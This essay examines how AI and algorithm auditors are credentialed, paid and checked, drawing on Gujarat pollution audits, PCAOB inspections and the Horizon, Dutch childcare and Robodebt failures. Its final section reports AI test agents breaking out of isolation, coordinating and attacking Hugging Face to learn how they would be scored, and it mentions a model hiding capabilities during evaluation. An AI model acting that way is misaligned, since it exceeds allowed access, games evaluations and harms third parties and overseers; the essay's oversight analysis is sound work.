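The California Chamber of Commerce used much the same argument against AB 1405, the state's bill to register AI auditors. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's representative told a legislative committee that the bill was premature because the field lacked objective standards, and that a registry without clear standards "will breed distrust". The head of the Transparency Coalition, a group that supports AI regulation, compared AI audits to financial audits and called the bill "a good first step".

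Supporters can reply that standards often develop after a profession does. New York created the CPA title in 1896, but for decades afterwards auditors did not routinely have to watch a client count its stock or ask customers to confirm what they owed. In 1938, investigators discovered that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented nearly $20 million of stock and customer debts, which its auditors had missed. The profession then made both checks standard. Without an organised profession, it would have been harder to change what thousands of auditors did.

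The same history also supports the ACM's side, because for about 40 years investors relied on licensed auditors who did not have to do two of the most basic checks. The knowledge AI auditors need is settled only in some areas. An examiner could fairly test whether someone can choose a sample size, calculate an impact ratio or spot an SQL injection. But as the sandbagging experiment showed, there is no good exam answer yet for how to establish that a large model isn't hiding a dangerous ability. A certificate that covers only the settled areas could still be useful if the certifier clearly states what it leaves out.

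### Registers, designations and licences

Governments have mostly started with something weaker than a licence.

| Measure | What it does | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Requires auditors to register before they offer or carry out certain AI audits | 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Requires the state to set criteria for approving expert organisations, which nobody has to use | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
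| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of a framework for such organisations | Report due by 1 November 2026 |
| UK roadmap | Plans a code of ethics and a skills framework, and later certification or registration | Code of ethics due in the first year |

Both Californian bills became law on 9 September 2026. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must give the state a business address, a short description of its services, the standards it follows and any certifications it holds. The auditor doesn't have to pass an exam or show that it has found an error, and the state must announce that registration is not an endorsement. AB 1405 covers audits of the controls and procedures a company needs to comply with state law, so someone who only tests a chatbot's answers might not have to register.

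AB 1405 could still improve audits in other ways. It requires auditors to describe anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess, and any important gaps in their evidence or access. Under such a rule, readers of HireVue's audit could have learned about gaps within the audit, but not about the products the company had left out of its scope. The state can also collect complaints and discipline auditors by removing them from the register. Discipline was the part of the accountant's licence that seemed to make a difference in the cheating cases.

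AB 1405 treats accountants oddly. It requires an audit team to have the skills for the particular audit, including any specialist expertise, but licensed Californian accountants automatically satisfy this and other rules if they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards also require competence, so an accountant who did an audit knowing nothing about AI would be breaking them. However, the state's accountancy board investigates complaints, and its work doesn't usually involve machine learning.

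SB 813 comes closer to certifying expertise. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and by the start of 2028 a state agency must decide how to choose "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants employ people with enough technical expertise, and it must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Companies don't have to hire a designated auditor, but a court can consider an audit if someone sues over harm from an AI system.

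The agency has not had to settle its criteria yet, so it could ask applicants to examine a system with planted errors and report what they find. That would be better evidence of expertise than a list of qualifications. The agency would need new test systems regularly, because the exam scandals show how quickly answers can spread.

Virginia's original bill would have had a state agency license organisations that assess AI, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The legislature reduced the bill to a study, which the governor approved in April. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) requires a state commission to consider several topics, including whether anyone can measure the risks of AI well enough and how other states assess AI. The commission must study licensing only if it first decides that the state should have a framework. In Congress, House members released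 a discussion draft in June 2026 that would also require such organisations to have a licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026).

The UK government considered certifying individual auditors, certifying their methods and accrediting their firms, and decided that certifying or registering individuals was the most promising option in the near term. It rejected certifying methods for now, partly because doing so could suggest agreement on best practice where there was none. An exam for individuals has the same problem, since somebody has to decide which answers are right. The government's roadmap partly deals with this by having a consortium write a code of ethics and work out what skills auditors need before certification begins. BCS, a professional body for IT, is leading that work, according to techUK's *DSIT's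 AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

### Certifying a person or a team

Another problem with all of these credentials is that one person rarely knows enough to audit a complicated system. Maurice Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, thinks an audit team must match each role on the development team. If the developer has data engineers, model trainers and people who design the screens that staff use, the auditors should include someone who can question each of them as an equal.

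The hospital software that ranked patients by cost shows why this could help. A data scientist could confirm that it predicted cost accurately, and a doctor could explain that sick patients do not all receive the same amount of care. An exam that tested one person on both subjects would probably test neither in much depth. AB 1405 similarly requires the members of an audit team to have the necessary skills collectively.

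But an audit team that mirrors the developer's can have the same gaps. If a company builds a benefits program without anyone who understands the rules on self-employed income, an audit team that matches its staff role by role won't have such a person either. Audit teams also need people who know things the developer's staff didn't, such as a welfare adviser who sees what happens when a payment stops.

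## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

A skilled auditor may find an error and still leave it out of the report. The organization being audited usually chooses and pays the audit firm, and often decides what the firm examines and how much of the report the public can read. A field experiment in India measured how much these arrangements affect auditors' honesty. US inspections of accounting firms show that checking auditors helps, but that the inspectors also need to be checked.

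### Why an auditor might stay silent

Consider an audit firm that earns $200,000 a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the work for five years. The client is worth $1 million to the firm. If a critical report has a 50% chance of losing the client, honesty has an expected cost of $500,000. A false report might cost the firm $10 million in fines and lost business if anyone discovered it, but with a 2% chance of discovery the expected cost is only $200,000. On money alone, honesty pays only if:

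chance of discovery × cost of discovery > chance of losing the client × value of the client

A regulator could re-examine enough audits to raise the chance of discovering a false report to 20%, making the expected cost of a false report $2 million. It could also have someone other than the developer choose the auditor, who would then no longer risk losing work by writing a critical report.

Few auditors would make this calculation deliberately, but they may favor a client without doing so. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

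An audited organization can also limit the effect of an honest auditor by narrowing the audit, not publishing it (as some New York employers did), or hiring a different firm the next year.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Under the original rules, a factory hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

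These auditors worked in four-person teams, which needed degrees in relevant subjects and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could withdraw certification from anyone who filed a false report. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

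Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories in the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 factories to the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
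- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- From the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at factories in the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors in the old system reported that 7% of factories were over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. A reading slightly below the limit was presumably less likely to attract attention than a very low one.

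The table shows results for all the pollutants, worked out from the study's estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the engineers | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Gap (false passes) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Assuming auditors never reported a violation where there was none, they reported 35% of violations under the old system and 86% under the new one. This can rarely be measured, because in most audits nobody independently checks the same thing soon afterwards.

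Some of the gap may not be the auditors' fault, because factories knew when the auditors were coming and could have run their pollution controls harder that day. But that would not easily explain why so many reported readings fell just under the limit. About 30% of factories filed no audit report in a given year. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the missing reports, the estimated fall in false passes was 19 percentage points instead of 23.

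Some firms worked in both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading at factories in the new system than in the old one. Attracting better auditors therefore can't fully explain why the new system worked. These firms already knew how to measure pollution, so more training or a harder exam would not have addressed the main problem.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system polluted on average 0.21 standard deviations less than the other factories, a fall of 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was not statistically significant. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which was also not significant.

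The reductions seem to have come mostly from the dirtiest factories, which cut their pollution a lot but often stayed over the limit. Counting the factories that passed would therefore have missed most of the benefit, just as counting errors can miss most of the harm. The dirtiest factories had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the factories had their water or electricity cut off at least once.

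The average fall is partly due to a few factories that were very dirty under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were real, because those factories also had long records of violations.

Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the factory nor the regulator can choose one, and factories pay a fixed price.

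### Which parts could carry over to algorithms

The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. Rechecks may also help on their own, since auditors in the old system became more accurate after someone had recently rechecked their work. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, factories could still shop for a lenient auditor if fees rose without random assignment, and randomly assigned auditors couldn't afford to take the measurements if the fee were too low.

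Random assignment would be easiest for common products such as hiring tools, which many firms can audit. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were available in the first year. Few organisations can examine the largest AI models, and some of those organisations also do paid work for the developers, so a random draw might include only two or three eligible auditors.

It would be simpler for a regulator to charge each developer a fee and pay the auditor from a central fund. Gujarat could use one flat rate because about 90% of the factories made textiles, but a fee that covers auditing a résumé screener would pay for very little work on a large language model.

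Repeat checks suit some audits better than others. In New York's bias audits, a second auditor could recalculate the impact ratios from the same applicant records and should get exactly the same answer. For a chatbot, the developer would have to keep the version that the first auditor tested, and even two honest auditors would get different results by chance. If the chatbot fails 3% of the time and each auditor asks 1,000 random questions, each will usually find between 19 and 41 failures. A regulator should be suspicious only if the gap is larger than chance can explain, or if the same auditor always finds fewer failures. Repeat checks don't suit audits that judge whether a company's safety policy is adequate, because there is no measurement for a second auditor to repeat.

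Paying bonuses for accuracy requires someone to know the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something, then bases the inspector's pay on whether they report the change. Planted errors, already a way to test credentials, could be used similarly to reward accuracy in software audits if auditors didn't know which systems contained them.

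Better incentives cannot give auditors a method they lack. The engineers in Gujarat could measure particulates reliably, but nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a large AI model has a hidden dangerous ability. Better incentives would at least lead auditors to admit this. The Gujarat experiment also relied on a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. More honest bias audits would change less in New York, where an employer can legally ignore a bad result.

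### What an inspection of auditors shows

Financial auditing has had a version of the repeat check since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the PCAOB in 2002. PCAOB staff inspect accounting firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The most widely quoted result is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means inspectors concluded that the firm signed its opinion without gathering enough suitable evidence to support it.

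The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes one such audit, of a company selling everyday consumer goods. Deloitte tested no controls over whether parts of the business recorded sales at the right prices, and some of its sales samples were too small.

Inspectors can make such a finding even if the company's accounts were right. They usually can't tell whether the accounts were right, because they see only what the auditor kept and what the company published, not the company's own books. A clean inspection covers only parts of an audit, and the accounts could still be wrong.

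The percentage also can't show how often a firm's audits are deficient, because most inspected audits aren't chosen at random. Of the 64 Deloitte audits inspected in 2025, inspectors chose 48 because they looked risky and 12 at random, and a specialist team picked the other four. All the deficient audits in 2024 and 2025 were among those chosen for risk, so none of the 24 chosen at random over those two years was deficient. By the same formula that sets sample sizes for invoices, this result is still compatible with a true deficiency rate of up to about 12%.

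### Better audits or a softer regulator

Inspection results for the largest US audit firms have improved quickly (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
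| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) calls the results meaningful progress. It adds that deficiencies rarely lead to restatements, and that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 resulted in one. The Center represents the firms that audit listed companies, so it has an interest in both claims.

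A September 2026 analysis on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog raises more doubt about the drop in the Big Four's combined rate to 8% in 2025. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. The analysis puts the odds that chance alone explains the drop from 2024 at about 1 in 14,000. Meanwhile, the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the organization's budget and staff.

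The dates of the 2026 inspection reports might also mean that PwC and EY persuaded the PCAOB or the SEC to remove findings. In 2025, all four Big Four reports had the same date. In 2026, the PCAOB dated two of them 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. A firm can challenge draft findings before the PCAOB and then ask the SEC to review the final ones, which could explain the later dates. The blog's author admits that this is speculation, since the law keeps the process secret. Such challenges do happen, however, and the PCAOB (2026) updated another inspection report after an SEC review.

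Some of the improvement is probably real. The fall from 26% to 20% appeared in reports that the previous board had approved, and BDO and Grant Thornton also improved in 2025. But the final drop is hard to explain. The odds of 1 in 14,000 rule out luck, but not a change in which audits the inspectors chose or how strictly they judged them. The PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year.

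Results elsewhere slightly support the sceptics. Regulators in 52 jurisdictions found problems in 35% of the audits they inspected at the six largest international networks in 2025, up from 26% in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. If new technology had transformed these networks' audits everywhere, that figure should have fallen. However, the US firms may have improved on their own.

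The low number of restatements doesn't settle the question either, because it leaves out undiscovered errors. Erica Williams noted as PCAOB chair that restatements tend to rise when companies change auditors, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chair Williams Criticizes Restatements as Indicator of Audit Quality*. A better test would be to have outside reviewers apply the 2023 criteria to a random sample of the 2025 audit files.

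The next inspection results may be even harder to interpret, because the new board plans to focus on each firm's overall quality control system instead of deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. That could reveal why a firm keeps making the same mistake, but it would also give inspections some of the weaknesses of management-system certificates.

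### Whether inspections improve audits

Several studies suggest that inspections improve audits, at least when inspectors find deficiencies. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) found that after inspectors reported more deficiencies, auditors gave more clients a failing opinion on their internal controls. The clients who received these opinions generally deserved them, so the auditors had not simply become more cautious. The auditors' fees also rose, probably because they did more work.

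Aobdia, in *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, found a similar response to individual inspections. After a Part I.A finding, auditors put more effort into the inspected client and other clients of the same office or partner. But when inspectors found nothing wrong, auditors put less effort into that client afterwards, and the quality of its financial reporting declined. Auditors appear to have learned how much work was enough to pass. If so, a regulator that lowers its standard may get worse audits in later years, even while its published inspection results look better.

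Clients were more likely to change auditors after an inspection finding and less likely to after a clean inspection. Some may have wanted a more careful auditor. But if a finding loses an audit firm business regardless of what caused the finding, firms have a strong reason to dispute findings as well as to avoid them.

Other evidence comes from foreign companies listed in the US, because some governments do not let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* found that auditors open to inspection did better audits. This evidence is weaker because countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways that affect audits. Investors also seem to trust companies' figures more when their auditors are publicly overseen, though the figures may not be more accurate. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*,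 found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news once this oversight had begun.

### BF Borgers

Inspectors can also find a bad auditor without stopping it. BF Borgers, a Colorado accounting firm, had the eighth-largest number of listed clients in the US in 2023, many of them very small companies. It also audited Trump Media, Donald Trump's social media business. *Trump Media's accounting firm has a 100% deficiency rate* (Beyoud, White and Iacone, 2024) reports that PCAOB inspectors found multiple deficiencies in every BF Borgers audit they examined over two annual inspections. The firm had more than doubled its clients between 2019 and 2021 without adding enough staff, and one person was responsible for 147 audits, whereas Gujarat's rules allowed a team of four no more than 15.

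In May 2024, the SEC charged the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud affecting more than 1,500 company filings (SEC, 2024). According to the SEC, staff copied the previous year's working papers, changed the dates and presented them as new. The papers recorded planning meetings and reviews that never happened. At least 75% of the filings relied on work that broke auditing standards. The firm and Borgers agreed to pay $14 million and accepted a permanent ban from auditing listed companies, without admitting or denying the findings.

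Almost every safeguard was in place. The firm was licensed and registered, auditing standards required a second reviewer, and inspectors had checked its work and found it badly deficient. Canada's regulator had stopped it from taking new clients in Canada, and Colorado's accountancy board had fined Borgers $5,000 over audits of retirement plans, according to the NZ Herald. But companies could still hire the firm until the SEC acted, when more than 170 listed companies had to find new auditors.

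The SEC's case shows how little an auditor's poor inspection record matters when the client chooses the auditor. Investors want a careful auditor, but a struggling company may only want a signature. The case was about the audits, so it doesn't show how many of the clients' accounts were wrong. The inspectors recognised the problem and reported it, and the delay came at the last link in the five-link chain.

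### Who will audit AI developers in Illinois

The new Illinois law, SB 315, gives the developer much of the control that factories had in Gujarat's old system. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It requires yearly audits of large developers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, starting in 2028. California and New York only require such developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

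As a safeguard, the law bars the auditor from having any financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a summary from before the governor signed the bill. The auditor also gets better access than most outside researchers. The developer must give it everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

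A rule against paying for a good result doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor the next year, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient even on a fixed fee. The safeguards in Gujarat also seemed sound as written, but they failed because factories picked the auditors and hardly anyone checked the readings.

Audits may also be difficult to check in Illinois, where the law gives no state body an explicit right to see an unredacted audit report, according to DLA Piper (2026). Developers must keep the full version while they use the model and for five years afterwards, so a court might obtain it after something has gone wrong. Before then, a regulator that wanted to compare the auditor's evidence with its own tests might have to rely on what the developer chose to show it.

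Levi and colleagues report that the auditor must also have technical expertise in frontier AI safety and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The accounting standards of that name were written for company accounts. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) objects that the law describes a profession that does not exist. The requirement may help create one, but the first auditors will have considerable freedom to decide what counts as good practice, and developers will choose which of them to hire.

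The White House accord of September 2026 is even less specific, providing for outside assessment of AI without defining who qualifies to do it. A company could satisfy the accord by using a demanding research group or a consultancy that mostly reads documents, and the public might not know the difference.

### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has proposed embedding evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could learn things that an auditor who visits once a year would probably miss, such as how staff use a model before its release or which worrying results a team decided not to follow up. They could also re-examine the model each time it changed, when a yearly report might already be out of date.

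Critics object that the evaluators would be captured, meaning they would come to serve the company they were supposed to examine. They would eat lunch with its engineers, rely on them for access and perhaps hope to work there later. Research by Bazerman and others supports this worry. The Gujarat experiment partly answers it, since auditors who had been misreporting for factories became much more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory, so the experiment provides little evidence about evaluators who spend every day with the company's staff.

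An evaluator whom the company can dismiss is in much the same position as an auditor it can decline to rehire. It would be safer for an outside body to employ the evaluators and move them between companies, and for people with no ties to the company to repeat a random sample of their tests. The risk depends on these details, which a proposal can easily leave out. Amodei's own company would be among those examined, which is another reason to settle them before relying on the idea.

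### Independence rules and levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed plan for independent audits of this kind. It proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. Auditors, not developers, would be able to choose how to measure a system's safety.

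They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far an auditor had to take the developer's word:

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on information from the company | Recommended for frontier AI generally |
| 2 | More access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider look at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
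| 3 | Fewer assumptions and wider coverage than level 2 | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels would make it harder to pass off a narrow audit as a broad one. A customer who saw "level 1" would know that the developer had supplied much of the evidence. The levels would also make clear that no audit can yet rule out that a developer deliberately misled its auditor. But a level describes what the auditor was supposed to do. BF Borgers' working papers also described a proper audit, so somebody would have to check that the auditor had done the work a level 2 audit requires.

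Brundage and colleagues recommend a body modelled on the PCAOB to do this, with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That would go further than California's register of auditors. They are more tentative about payment. They call for urgent work on alternatives to having the auditee pay, but don't make such an alternative a condition of independence. The Gujarat results suggest that this position is too weak, although we can't tell from them whether payment mattered more than random assignment or repeat checks.

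Many of the people who comment on audit rules would gain from more auditing. The 2026 proposal has contributors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models, and from the AI Underwriting Company, which sells certification and insurance. Accounting firms that praise independent assurance hope to sell it, and law firms that describe the new duties advise developers on meeting them. Their advice is still useful because people who do the work know its difficulties best. It is most credible when it supports measures that go against their own interests, such as random assignment of auditors and unannounced rechecks.

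A PCAOB for AI could also become lenient if its board changed after an election or developers privately persuaded it to drop findings. The PCAOB keeps draft findings secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the fall to 8% reflects better audits or dropped findings. An AI version could publish how many findings its inspectors proposed, how many the board removed and why, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

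## How harmful algorithm failures came to light, and what followed

When a harmful failure becomes public, courts and inquiries can sometimes work out who had examined the system, what they noticed and who ignored them. In three of the best-documented failures, public bodies demanded money that people did not owe. In a fourth, in July 2026, AI agents broke into another company's computers. Starting from the harm, one can ask whether the examination covered the fault, whether the examiners had the evidence to find it, whether they recognised and reported it, and whether anyone acted on the report.

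### Horizon

The UK's government-owned Post Office began using Fujitsu's Horizon accounting software in 1999 to record sales and cash in its branches. Independent subpostmasters ran most branches and generally had to repay any shortfall. Bugs sometimes made Horizon show shortfalls that didn't exist. Horizon's errors led prosecutors to accuse more than 900 subpostmasters of stealing, and the Post Office itself prosecuted 700 people between 1999 and 2015, according to the BBC's *EY faces investigation over Post Office Horizon audit*. Some went to prison, some went bankrupt, and some died before they received compensation, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025).

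In December 2019, Fraser ruled in the High Court case *Bates & others -v- Post Office* (2019) that Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. He found that the first version was "not remotely robust" and that the online version that replaced it in 2010 was only slightly better. Fujitsu's staff could change or delete a branch's transactions without the subpostmaster knowing. They probably used such powers about once a day over the system's lifetime, according to the *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, but nobody can be sure, because this access was not logged before 2009 and until 2015 the logs recorded only when users logged on and off.

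The Post Office's financial auditors, Ernst & Young (EY), had noticed part of this problem eight years earlier. EY's *Management letter for the year ended 27 March 2011* (2011) told the Post Office that nobody was monitoring privileged access to Horizon, which lets a user bypass the normal limits. EY sampled 25 accounts that could release software changes to the live system and found that 11 should not have had that power, including nine belonging to people who had left Fujitsu. EY also examined 30 changes to Horizon and found no evidence that the Post Office had tested any of them. It warned that unrestricted access could lead to unauthorised or erroneous transactions.

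This was a good finding, but the auditors were not trying to protect subpostmasters. They reviewed the Post Office's controls to help them form an opinion on the company's accounts, and they wrote that the work was not mainly meant to discover weaknesses or fraud. A false shortfall of £20,000 could ruin a subpostmaster but would have been tiny to the auditors, at less than 0.2% of the £11.6 million that the Post Office had set aside for losses on savings stamps alone. They also wrote only for the board and management, and asked that nobody pass the letter to a third party without EY's consent, although a subpostmaster on trial for theft would have had a strong interest in reading it.

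EY had not found the bugs, and weak access controls don't prove misuse, but they were a reason to doubt the records that the Post Office was using in court. The Post Office agreed to improve its controls, and Fujitsu began reviewing who had access. Thirteen years later, the Post Office's *Internal Audit Report* (2024) still found too many users with privileged access across all branches. It covered access managed by the Post Office, not Fujitsu, so this was not exactly the same weakness.

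The Post Office also had chances to order a better examination. In 2010, Post Office executive Rod Ismay wrote an internal report that listed only reasons to trust Horizon. He later agreed at the public inquiry that he had been asked for "one side of the coin". The Post Office had discussed outside reports with EY and Deloitte, but both firms would have added significant caveats and limited how far a court could rely on their work. The Post Office did not pursue the idea, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report*. In 2012 it hired Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, whose interim report a year later described two defects that had affected 76 branches. The firm had not yet found a system-wide problem. The Post Office ended its work in 2015.

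The failure came to light mainly through the subpostmasters. Seven of them told their stories to the trade magazine Computer Weekly in 2009, and 555 eventually sued. Even then, the Post Office first denied that a log of known errors existed, then called it irrelevant, then said it belonged to Fujitsu.

Testing more branch accounts might not have exposed the problem sooner. Suppose 10,000 branches each submit monthly accounts, and a bug creates a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 sets. On average, the Post Office wrongly blames one subpostmaster a month, but an auditor who checks 300 sets has a 3% chance of seeing an error. A subpostmaster who telephones to complain about a false shortfall has already found one. But Horizon could not record that a figure was disputed, so anyone who relied on its data would have seen a debt with no sign that the subpostmaster had challenged it.

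After the judgment, Parliament passed a law in 2024 that quashed hundreds of convictions. The public inquiry has found that the company's leaders should have realised that Horizon had faults, but "maintained the fiction" that its figures were never wrong (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). The inquiry deliberately did not examine the financial auditors, but in April 2025 the UK's audit regulator opened an investigation into EY's audits for 2015 to 2018 (Financial Reporting Council, 2025, *Investigation regarding the audits of Post Office Limited by Ernst & Young LLP*). In July 2026, the inquiry's chair had yet to publish five of its six volumes, and wrote that they were months away (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

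### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. For years, it treated small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution, as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's allowance. Many families then owed tens of thousands of euros. The authority also wrongly labelled thousands of parents as fraudsters, which could stop them from repaying in affordable instalments.

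From 2013, a risk-scoring model helped choose which applications staff should check, and for some of that time one of its inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. An auditor with a list of the model's inputs could have found the nationality variable within minutes.

Removing it would have made the selection fairer, but much of the harm came after selection, when staff themselves applied the all-or-nothing repayment rule. The country's highest administrative court upheld that rule until October 2019. A bias audit limited to the model could have found equal selection rates for every group while the authority still demanded €30,000 over a missing signature.

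People who looked at the whole process recognised the problem. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Managers disregarded her advice. That August, the national ombudsman reported on 232 families whose payments the authority had stopped, and also recommended compensation. The parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept bringing cases, and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws worked with two members of parliament to obtain documents from the government. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month.

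The main failure therefore came after the error was reported. The ombudsman had the right scope, found the error and reported it publicly, but could only make recommendations.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to find benefit recipients who had earned more than they reported. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office's records were often yearly totals. The government's system divided the yearly total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

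Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits. The system would spread the money over all 26 fortnights and record earnings of A$1,000 in each. It would then calculate a debt, which the person could cancel only by finding old payslips or bank statements to disprove it.

The program did the division correctly, so a code reviewer looking for programming mistakes might have found nothing wrong. A reviewer who compared the code with the benefits law would have had a much better chance of finding the error. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law.

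Outside checks failed for different reasons. In 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and criticised how the government treated people, but did not settle whether the debts were lawful. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's investigators, so the investigation failed partly because it lacked evidence. Also in 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, and the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, so each ruling helped one person while the system kept sending letters to thousands of others.

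Recipients had been complaining publicly since late 2016. Legal aid lawyers brought a test case for Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt was unlawful. In 2020 it agreed to refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test, not to steal the answers.

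The harm happened while OpenAI was measuring the agents' skill at a set of tasks. That score would not have shown whether the agents stayed within the limits of the test. The public record does not establish how, if at all, OpenAI had checked the isolation beforehand, so it isn't clear whether the risk was examined badly or not at all.

OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in, and METR published its findings on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began. This was far quicker than in the other cases. One reason is that OpenAI had detailed records of what the agents did, while Fujitsu had almost no records of its staff's changes to branch accounts. The victim was also a technology company, which is much more likely to be listened to than a subpostmaster.

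The investigation was still less independent than a public inquiry. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes and a later compromise of its own systems.

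METR stated that, apart from the cases it noted, the cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions. Its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledged that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but stood by their conclusions.

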